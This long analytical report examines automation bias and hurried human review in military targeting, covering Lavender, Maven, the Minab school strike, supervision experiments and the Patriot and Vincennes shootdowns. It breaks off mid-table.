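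The experiment also does not show that hurried people accept bad advice, because the computer never proposed an invalid match and using it was often sensible. The participant with the best score in the interrupted session trusted the algorithm, asked for a new plan after the orders changed, and then improved it by reassigning two missiles. Some others had refused to use the automation because they thought they could do better by hand, and they seemed to suffer most when the priorities changed. Several participants said afterwards that they should have asked for the computer's plan but had been under too much pressure to think straight.

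### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known claim about hurried review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published anonymous accounts by Israeli intelligence officers. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Officers reportedly treated Lavender's output as if it were a human decision, and Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) repeats this claim. The officers interviewed also said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the military knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases.

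What the operator checks matters as much as how long the check takes. Confirming that the target is a man catches a mistake only if the software has led the operator to a woman. It doesn't help when Lavender wrongly marks a male police officer or aid worker as a militant. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on the same question would still miss nearly all the same mistakes.

The Israeli military denied the account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

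Later reporting has also led some researchers to doubt the 20-second figure. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the first reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". They cite a 2024 article by Elizabeth Dwoskin of The Washington Post and conclude that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had accepted under their rules of engagement.

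Their remark is a footnote in an article about a survey of military cadets, and it doesn't settle the matter. Commanders who accept a certain rate of error may also accept a very short review, so evidence that they accepted errors is not evidence against short reviews. The military's denial concerns what its rules required, while the officers described what they did, and practice can fall short of rules. Israel used Lavender when choosing people to target, though the military and the officers describe its function differently. The 20-second review remains an allegation by anonymous officers, which the military denies.

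If the allegation is true, the number of names only partly explains it. Reviewing each of 37,000 people for ten minutes would take about 6,200 hours. Twenty reviewers on eight-hour shifts would finish in 39 days, and 100 reviewers would finish in eight days. Suspected militants move around, so some opportunities to strike would have passed during that time. But reviewers can check whether a man belongs to an armed group before anyone knows where he will be that night, and wait only to check who is near him.

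### Tempo in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces had hit 5,500 targets by March 11, according to Washington Post reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They used Maven on a larger scale than in any earlier war.

Officials and researchers agree that Maven made targeting faster, but their figures cover different parts of the work. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Maven had helped cut the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in the region from weeks to hours. Kahn and colleagues describe information reaching senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. In a video message quoted by RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, spoke of sifting vast amounts of data in seconds.

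None of these figures measures how long a person spent checking a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day, the same number as in the staffing illustration. Twenty-one reviewers could have given each suggestion ten minutes, but the actual number of reviewers is not public.

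Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* treats Cooper's remarks as apparent confirmation that American forces had reached the Army's goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. But Cooper had said that some processes took seconds instead of hours or days, which doesn't show how many decisions were made in an hour.

The published strike figures are also much lower. Hitting 5,500 targets in 12 days means about 19 an hour, or one every three minutes. The rate of decisions must have been higher, because commanders also dismiss targets and the first days were probably busier. But even at 1,000 decisions an hour, a reviewer would have only 3.6 seconds for each if one person made them all, while 100 people sharing them would have six minutes for each.

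### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The city's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, though other counts differ, including a higher one from Iranian state media. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, according to an official quoted by Michigan Public (2026). The military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit, another official told the Associated Press (2026), but by July the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings.

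Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from anonymous officials and leaks. These sources broadly agree that American forces believed they were attacking an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times report, says that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019. The building had become a school. The note did not reach the strike's planners because their systems were not connected to the ones that held it.

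A lack of time can't explain the strike on the Iranian school. The school was a fixed target, and the information that would have saved it had existed for about seven years. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that planned targets normally go through a review 24 to 48 hours before an attack. Even with two days, a reviewer relying on an old file would have seen a military site. Public information showed a school there, and satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but someone had to compare new pictures with old ones to notice the change. Military experts told Semafor that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

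The number of possible targets may be part of the reason. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that planners added hundreds of locations to lists of possible targets in the weeks before the attack, each with large amounts of intelligence, some of it years old. Comparing pictures of one site is quick, but doing it for every site on a list growing by hundreds takes a lot of analysts' time, and the work has to start before the war does. It is not clear, though, whether the school was among the new locations. Planners may already have had it on file for years as part of the neighbouring base.

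Accounts differ on AI's part in the strike. Semafor's sources blame people for failing to keep the target data up to date. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were at fault. It also reported that Claude helped to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

The strongest claim against the software came in October. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relays a Bloomberg story about an unpublished Pentagon report, which reportedly found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI all contributed to the attack. This account is secondhand, and the public could not check it against the report. DeCamp edits news for Antiwar.com, which campaigns against American wars.

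These accounts don't necessarily conflict. People may have left a wrong entry in a database, and planners may then have trusted software that presented it as current. "Overreliance" could refer to that trust, or to planners cutting back a human check because they expected the software to do it. The two failures need different remedies, and only the full report could show which one occurred.

The report has been delayed. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, Egypt Independent reports, and an official attributed the further delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In May the head of Central Command told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth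 reportedly told Pentagon staff that the public would not see the report before the November 3 elections.

### The argument that approval has become too fast

Critics of military AI see Minab as part of a wider problem. On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), led by one Democrat and one Republican from the House of Representatives. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none came from the Pentagon or Palantir, the company behind Maven. One worked for Human Rights Watch, which had already called for a moratorium on targeting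 decisions based on AI in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

The AI Now Institute and Airwars had made the argument more fully in July, in *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. Their report draws on a recent book about American military AI. As Antipov recounts, it describes some operations in which people took direct part in only two of a strike's six stages and partly supervised one more, while the other three ran automatically.

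On this view, a reviewer's time can look adequate and still be too short. Suppose analysts used to spend two days gathering and translating reports about a building, and then a commander took ten minutes to decide. If software does the gathering in five minutes, the commander still has ten, but nobody has the two days in which the analysts could notice something odd. To make up for that, the commander would have to check the original reports behind the summary, which takes longer than ten minutes. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that people tend to accept an algorithm's recommendations without corroborating them.

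It is harder to say whether software has made this worse. Human analysts also mistranslate reports and overlook notes, and the old file on the Minab site was apparently the result of human failure. The strike in the AI Now and Airwars report is fictional, so it can't show how much time real operators have.

Some of this could be learned from military records if they showed how long each reviewer spent on a target, which sources the reviewer opened and which proposals came from software. American records may not even identify the software's proposals. When Shabibi and Croft asked about a strike that had killed a civilian, a military spokesperson told them there was "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had used AI (*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026).

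## Experiments on whether supervisors catch machine errors

Researchers can plant a machine error in an experiment and count how many people notice it. Most of these experiments compare how people perform with right and wrong advice. To find out whether the wrong advice misled anyone, researchers also need a group that works on the same problem without advice, because some problems are so hard that many people would get them wrong anyway.

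### Redirecting a missile in flight

The Tactical Tomahawk is a version of the US Navy's cruise missile that an operator can redirect after launch. The Navy expected to fire up to 128 missiles in one strike. If an enemy air defence launcher then appeared, an operator would have to choose which missile to send to it. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should recommend which missile to choose.

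The researchers trained 64 undergraduates for about an hour and a half, after excluding six who did badly on a quiz about the symbols. Each student got a printed table with missiles down the side and targets across the top. A number in brackets meant the missile could still reach that target, and showed how long the operator had left to redirect it. The student circled a missile, with no stated time limit, while a classmate timed the choice with a stopwatch. Each student did this twice, once with the plain table and once with symbols that ranked the three best missiles.

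Half of the students received a piece of intelligence that the ranking algorithm could not use, which made the software's recommendation wrong. For instance, a warning that another target will soon appear may be a reason to hold back the missile that can circle longest.

Students decided significantly faster with a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. They chose the right missile less often when the recommendation was wrong (p = 0.024, meaning a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the recommendation made no difference). This p-value is less reliable than it looks because Cummings and Guerlain compared two groups of students using a test meant for paired answers from the same people. The students with a wrong recommendation also had an extra fact to weigh, so part of the gap may have arisen because their problem was harder.

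Sarter and Schroeder studied pilots dealing with ice in flight. Compared with pilots who received no advice, those who received accurate advice did better and those who received wrong advice did worse.

Apart from practice, the students saw the software's ranking only once, so months of good advice can't be why they followed a wrong recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain left the ranking out of their next prototype.

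### Approving an action without foreseeing it

Experienced operators also approve actions they should refuse. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots each fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The automation proposed actions for the pilots to accept or disallow. Each descent contained a different conflict, which the pilots had to notice to refuse the action or step in.

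In some descents, the instruction itself contained conflicting goals. For example, a controller might tell a pilot to descend steeply and slow down at the same time, which an airliner can't always do. In other descents, the instruction made sense but the automation carried it out inappropriately. Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They were particularly bad at catching faults in how the automation carried out the instruction, and missed the most when it did more than they expected.

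When automation adds a change the pilot didn't want, the change is hard to catch because the part the pilot asked for looks right. Suppose a drone operator approves a move to a new search area, and the software also deletes the drone's planned return for fuel. Everything on the approval screen may be true, so the operator will notice the problem only by predicting what the drone will do next and comparing that with what they want it to do. Olson and Sarter attributed the missed conflicts to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty predicting its behaviour.

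Every descent in this experiment had a conflict, but pilots meet far fewer on ordinary flights. Pilots who spotted a conflict in the first descent had a reason to look for another in the second. If this made them more alert, they would probably miss more conflicts on a routine flight.

### Drones whose advice is usually right

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) planted much rarer errors. Their 12 participants supervised one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets, under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Some participants had a decision aid that was always right and others had one that was right 95% of the time. The researchers didn't tell participants which one they had.

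Consent produced the best results in this experiment, but not in the follow-up study. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* also reports that when the aid was less reliable, people trusted it less as the number of drones grew, but trusted it more when they took an active part in planning and decisions.

At 95% accuracy, an operator who sees 40 proposals sees two wrong ones, so a study of twelve people can't precisely estimate how many such errors operators catch. Cummings and Mitchell also point out that Ruff and colleagues did not set the level of automation separately for each control loop. If requiring consent helped, it is unclear whether it helped with the route or with the targets.

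*Automation Architecture* also summarizes work by Dunlap and colleagues (2006), who tested teams of four, six and eight combat drones that proposed their own targets and routes. An operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit a different one. In one experiment, operators began accepting the proposals automatically because the proposals were usually right, and the drones attacked more non-targets at the higher levels of automation.

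Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 participants use software aids in a targeting simulation to match enemy units with friendly units that could attack them. Some aids only organized the information, while others recommended what to do. The aids were right either 60% or 80% of the time. Participants decided faster when the aid was right. When an 80% accurate aid was wrong, recommendations reduced participants' accuracy more than organized information did. Both kinds of help reduced accuracy when a 60% accurate aid was wrong.

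A plausible reason is that a recommendation lets people choose without reading the information, which they would have to read if it were only organized for them. They have more reason to skip the reading when the aid has been right four times out of five.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain why supervisors miss machine errors. An operator with several tasks has to divide attention among them. As the software keeps getting things right, the operator looks at it less and spends the time on whatever seems to need it more. They found the effect mainly when people had other tasks to do at the same time, and in experts as well as beginners.

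In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied errors of omission, in which people fail to notice a problem that automation has not flagged. Their participants did a steering task, managed fuel, and monitored software that was meant to detect engine faults. When the software's reliability stayed constant, participants caught only about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about four-fifths. People whose only task was to monitor the engine caught nearly all of them.

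A later review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, similarly concluded that people made significantly more automation bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

The operator's behaviour isn't necessarily careless. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes and always finds a mistake if there is one. If one proposal in ten is wrong, the operator finds a mistake every 20 minutes of checking, on average. If one in a thousand is wrong, it takes more than 33 hours. During those hours other drones need help, and the operator sees check after check change nothing. The operator also gets little practice in recognizing mistakes.

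More reliable software may still be the better choice, even if people check it badly. These invented figures show how it can be safer on most days and more dangerous on a few:

| Software | Errors per 1,000 proposals | Share the operator catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Right 99% of the time | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| The same 99% software, after snow cuts its accuracy to 90% | 100 | 20% | 80 |

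In normal weather, the better software makes so few errors that fewer get through, even though its operator catches only a fifth of them. In snow, it makes as many errors as the worse software, but four times as many get through because its operator has lost the habit of checking. The operator would eventually check more after noticing a few mistakes, but in targeting, each mistake missed before then could be a strike on the wrong people.

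### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people worthless machine advice during a simulated drone task. They ran the same task with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online, and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

In each of 12 trials, a participant saw eight grey pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried, with no time limit. A robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, gave its own view, and the participant could keep or change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed in a randomly chosen half of the trials, so its advice was right half the time.

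| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the other half of the trials, where the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer, so accuracy hardly changed. Overall accuracy fell to about 63% in the laboratory and 53% online.

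People followed the robot selectively. They were more likely to change their first answer when it was wrong, when they felt unsure of it, and when it was "enemy". The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size humanoid in the room had no more influence than one on a screen, and a plain machine that gave its view in a text box persuaded people in 65.1% of disagreements. The text-box result is the most relevant to military software, which usually has no face.

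Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a strong tendency to overtrust AI. People did trust the robot more than was warranted, but they had few ways to find that out. Nobody told them which answers were right, and the symbol was no longer visible, so they could check the robot's answer only against their own memory. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own 2.85, so it was sensible for them to side with the robot.

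The frequency of disagreement was a weak clue to the robot's accuracy. If their mistakes were unrelated, a person who is right 72% of the time and a robot that is right 90% of the time would disagree in about four trials out of 12. This robot disagreed in about six, a difference few people would notice while trying to remember symbols.

The task also differs from most reviews of a proposed strike, because an operator can normally look at the video again. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures. It is most like a case in which the picture is too poor to settle the question and the operator has no other information.

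People can be much more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military settings, many participants doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none of those advised by a robot described following it blindly. But people who defer to a machine may give other reasons when they explain their decision. Targeting software rarely presents its output as moral advice. An operator who would reject a computer's advice on whether to kill may accept its label of "launcher" as a fact and approve the strike because of it.

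### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a far larger group for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveying 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian participants all lived in cities.

Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with no time pressure, they had either ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. The first five were easier. In some of the harder ones, the researchers completely hid one of the three features.

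In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and said it had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. They decided at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong regardless of how well tested the adviser supposedly was.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people's response to AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to reject the advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew more. This pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. The finding for the most knowledgeable people is based mostly on their reported familiarity with AI and use of it, because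 only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 students on a compulsory course, offering a tiny number of bonus marks, and 236 completed the test. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

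Kahn and colleagues checked for automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where the picture contained enough information to find the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

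### Three ways to count the same mistakes

The adjusted rates are about twice as high mainly because they cover only trials in which the AI was wrong. The lower rates also count trials with correct advice, in which nobody could follow a wrong recommendation. Suppose a person gets AI advice 100 times, half of it wrong, and follows wrong advice four times. The error rate is 4% across all the advice but 8% across the wrong advice.

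Measuring how often people gave up a right answer because the AI disagreed requires counting only trials in which they were right at first and the AI then contradicted them. Neither rate is limited to those trials. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets gave up a right answer in about 10% of such trials and civilians in about 35%. These estimates are rough because participants had no time limit in practice, but they are more comparable to the 58% and 67% in Holbrook's experiments, which also count only disagreements. Comparing 3.9% with 58% would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two studies.

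The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that people were much more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. They say they analysed cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals look too large for that. The cadets completed 1,180 easier trials and got AI advice in about 44% of trials overall, which gives about 520 easier trials with advice, close to the 516 in the analysis. So the total seems to include trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed from the start.

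A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer may therefore be recorded as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues counted 229 rejections by cadets. The AI's advice would have been correct in about half of the 516 trials, or 258. If cadets had already been right in 77% of those, about 200 of the "rejections" were agreement, which would leave around 30 real ones. The 45% figure is therefore poor evidence that either group distrusted the AI.

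### Were the cadets better judges or just more stubborn?

Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets as better calibrated, meaning that their trust more closely matched the AI's reliability. But the cadets may simply have changed their minds less. In a test where half the advice is wrong, someone who can recognize the aircraft does well by ignoring the advice. The same habit would reduce accuracy with software that is right 95% of the time.

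There is some evidence that the cadets adjusted their trust to what they were told about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still going on. The civilians showed no clear difference. It makes sense to trust a tested system more, although in this experiment the description did not indicate how good the advice was. In combat, this habit would protect an operator only if the claims about testing were true.

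The civilians may also have had more reason to take advice. They scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing between two answers, even with unlimited time and immediate feedback. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by copying the AI. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a gap, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

They suggest that military education and AI training may explain the cadets' results, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. Cadets did know more about AI, but in the statistical model neither a person's AI background nor their attitude to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. This is evidence against the idea that AI knowledge protected the cadets, but it doesn't rule it out, because the model tested only for a steady rise or fall, and Horowitz and Kahn had found a curve that rises and then levels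 off.

The two groups are also hard to compare because the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had given millions of people experience of AI that sometimes sounded confident when it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognizing aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. But the earlier survey had found that even a little knowledge of AI affects how people respond to its advice. New tests of civilians and cadets in the same month would show whether the gap comes from the academy or from the three years in between.

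Cadets in the experiment changed their answers about as often in response to a human analyst (6.1%) as to an AI (6.5%), and the two rates were similarly close among civilians. Much of what the researchers measured may be a willingness to take advice from anyone, rather than the specific trust in machines that the term "automation bias" suggests.

These results do not cover errors of omission. Participants could revise their answer only after an adviser had offered an answer, so the researchers could not test whether anyone would notice an aircraft that the AI had not reported.

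### From students to trained crews

Only one of the main experiments tested professionals on the kind of automation they used in their jobs. In most of the experiments, the automation gave wrong advice far more often than a military would accept in service.

| Experiment | Participants | How often the machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Guerlain | 64 undergraduates | For half of the students |
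| Olson and Sarter | 30 airline pilots | A conflict in every descent |
| Ruff and colleagues | 12 people | Never, or 5% of the time |
| Rovira and colleagues | 18 people | 20% or 40% of the time |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online | Half the time |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | About half the time |

Trained crews have advantages that these participants lacked. An analyst who has studied launchers for years can spot a wrong label immediately. A crew can move the camera, ask another unit or wait, and may learn afterwards whether the target was what they thought. Using students in the Tomahawk test was less of a weakness than it may seem, because the Navy had no operators for the new missile yet, but someone who had planned real strikes would probably have seen sooner why the intelligence mattered.

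Other differences could make crews worse at catching errors. They may use the same software for months and see it succeed thousands of times, whereas most people in these experiments used theirs for minutes. They also deal with radio calls, other aircraft and tired colleagues. Having lives at stake might make them check more carefully, or might make them afraid to overrule a system that could turn out to be right.

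The airline pilots are the best evidence that professional skill alone doesn't prevent these errors, since they knew their aircraft and still approved actions they should have stopped. The cadets are evidence that groups can differ a good deal in how readily they follow wrong advice. But they were students in their early twenties taking a 12-minute online survey, and some will never work with targeting software. Researchers could reasonably expect the same kinds of error among drone crews, but they could not apply any of the percentages to a strike cell.

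To measure how often crews catch machine errors in practice, researchers would have to watch them use their own equipment over a long period and compare them with a group working without the software's advice. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 proposals, researchers would need about 50,000 decisions to observe 50 of its mistakes. They could plant more mistakes to save time, but crews who kept finding them would look harder, and the researchers would no longer be measuring how people behave when errors are rare.

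## What happened in combat under supervisory and direct control

Combat investigations cover trained crews using their own equipment with lives at stake, which the experiments could not. The best-documented cases come from air defence. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait after the system labelled them as missiles. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending towards them, although the ship's computers recorded it climbing.

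### Patriot's two modes

Patriot's radar detects objects, and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes it (management by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception). In either mode, an operator can abort the missile in flight.

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains the origin of its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and the system is more likely to mislabel an object. Hawley calls its software "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous cases badly, and says the automatic mode gave operators few opportunities to influence an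 engagement.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army was pleased with the system and kept relying on automatic mode.

### A Tornado labelled as a missile

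On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew on the ground was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. They got no answer and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

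The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Patriot's programmers had defined anti-radiation missiles broadly enough to cover types from around the world, and a Tornado descending to land fitted the definition. The inquiry thought they should have based it on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

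The IFF challenge gave the crew no independent evidence, because Patriot's software had already counted the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a missile. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although Mode 1 would not have helped if a power failure had silenced the whole transponder.

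Battalion headquarters had a wider picture of the airspace, which would have given the crew a real second source. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that the missiles fired themselves. It does not state which mode the system was in. It describes the crew launching the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode, but Hawley's account of the Army's habits suggests automatic.

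Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have changed the label as the aircraft's path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that held fire against a real anti-radiation missile could have died.

The American investigation found no negligence. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it concluded that the crew had followed the rules and that the failed transponder led to the wrong label. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among eight contributory factors.

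### An F/A-18 and an order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to "ready". Hawley thinks they wanted a second look before each shot. In effect, they improvised management by consent in a system built for management by exception.

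On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor used its own seeker to find its target in the last part of its flight. While searching for a ballistic missile, the seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

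Hawley gives no figure for how long the crew had, but notes that ballistic missile engagements are often too short for a crew even to ask the Air Force for permission. An Army board thought there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls the board's judgment hindsight bias.

Other accounts describe a more deliberate shot. In a summary quoted in a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, US Central Command, which ran the war, said that operators were convinced they were tracking a real missile and that the command centre ordered two missiles launched. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that two batteries made the same mistake and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. Hawley, however, says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

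If the centre ordered a launch, people chose to fire because they believed a false track. If it ordered the launchers to "ready", as Hawley says, the system fired before anyone had chosen to. His account is more specific, and he later studied the shootdowns for the Army, but it is not the official finding. The two accounts may describe the same order, since Hawley calls the "ready" order "tantamount to an order to engage" and a short summary could easily have recorded it as one.

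### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answered that nobody can expect people to do this reliably. An operator who has watched an uneventful screen for hours has lost track of what is in the sky and has to work it out again before making a sensible decision, with about a minute to do so on a night like that of the Tornado.

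The way crews were trained made this harder. Hawley writes that after 1991 the Army gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Soldiers practised set procedures until they could pass a certification test, then moved to other jobs before they became expert. They had little practice with cases in which the system was wrong. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) supports part of Hawley's account. According to the briefing, Patriot officers had spent twelve years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

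Hawley also blames a culture in which crews were expected to trust the system without question. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone is at the controls. A Pentagon advisory panel similarly found in 2005 that Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews.

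Hawley had warned the Army about most of this in a 1992 paper, so his explanation of the accidents was not simply hindsight. He says researchers in his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make, but are very weak at predicting how many or when.

The diagnosis fits some parts of the two cases better than others. Boredom explains little about the Tornado, because the Patriot crew noticed the symbol and challenged it. They lacked independent information and had learned to act without it. An alert crew with the same screen and the same minute to decide might also have fired. In the F/A-18 case, an alert officer might still have forgotten that "ready" also meant "fire", because the improvised procedure gave one command two effects. *Machine Failing* (2024) gives more weight to such causes. It argues that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contributed to the Patriot and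 Vincennes shootdowns.

### The airliner that was climbing

The original investigation supports only part of the common description of the Vincennes as the opposite kind of failure. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), for example, contrasts the Army's bias towards Patriot with the Navy's bias towards human judgment in using Aegis, the radar and combat system on the Vincennes, and treats Aegis as a case in which bias against automation did harm.

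On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes. The ship detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. He spent most of that time watching the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the consoles. Two missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

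The crew had several sources of information, and they did not agree.

| Source | What it showed about the airliner |
|---|---|
| The ship's tracking system | A steady climb, reaching 13,500 feet when the missiles hit, and a transponder code of the type civilian aircraft use |
| Text readouts on individual consoles | The tracking system's figures, including altitude |
| A separate display for transponder replies | For a moment, a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
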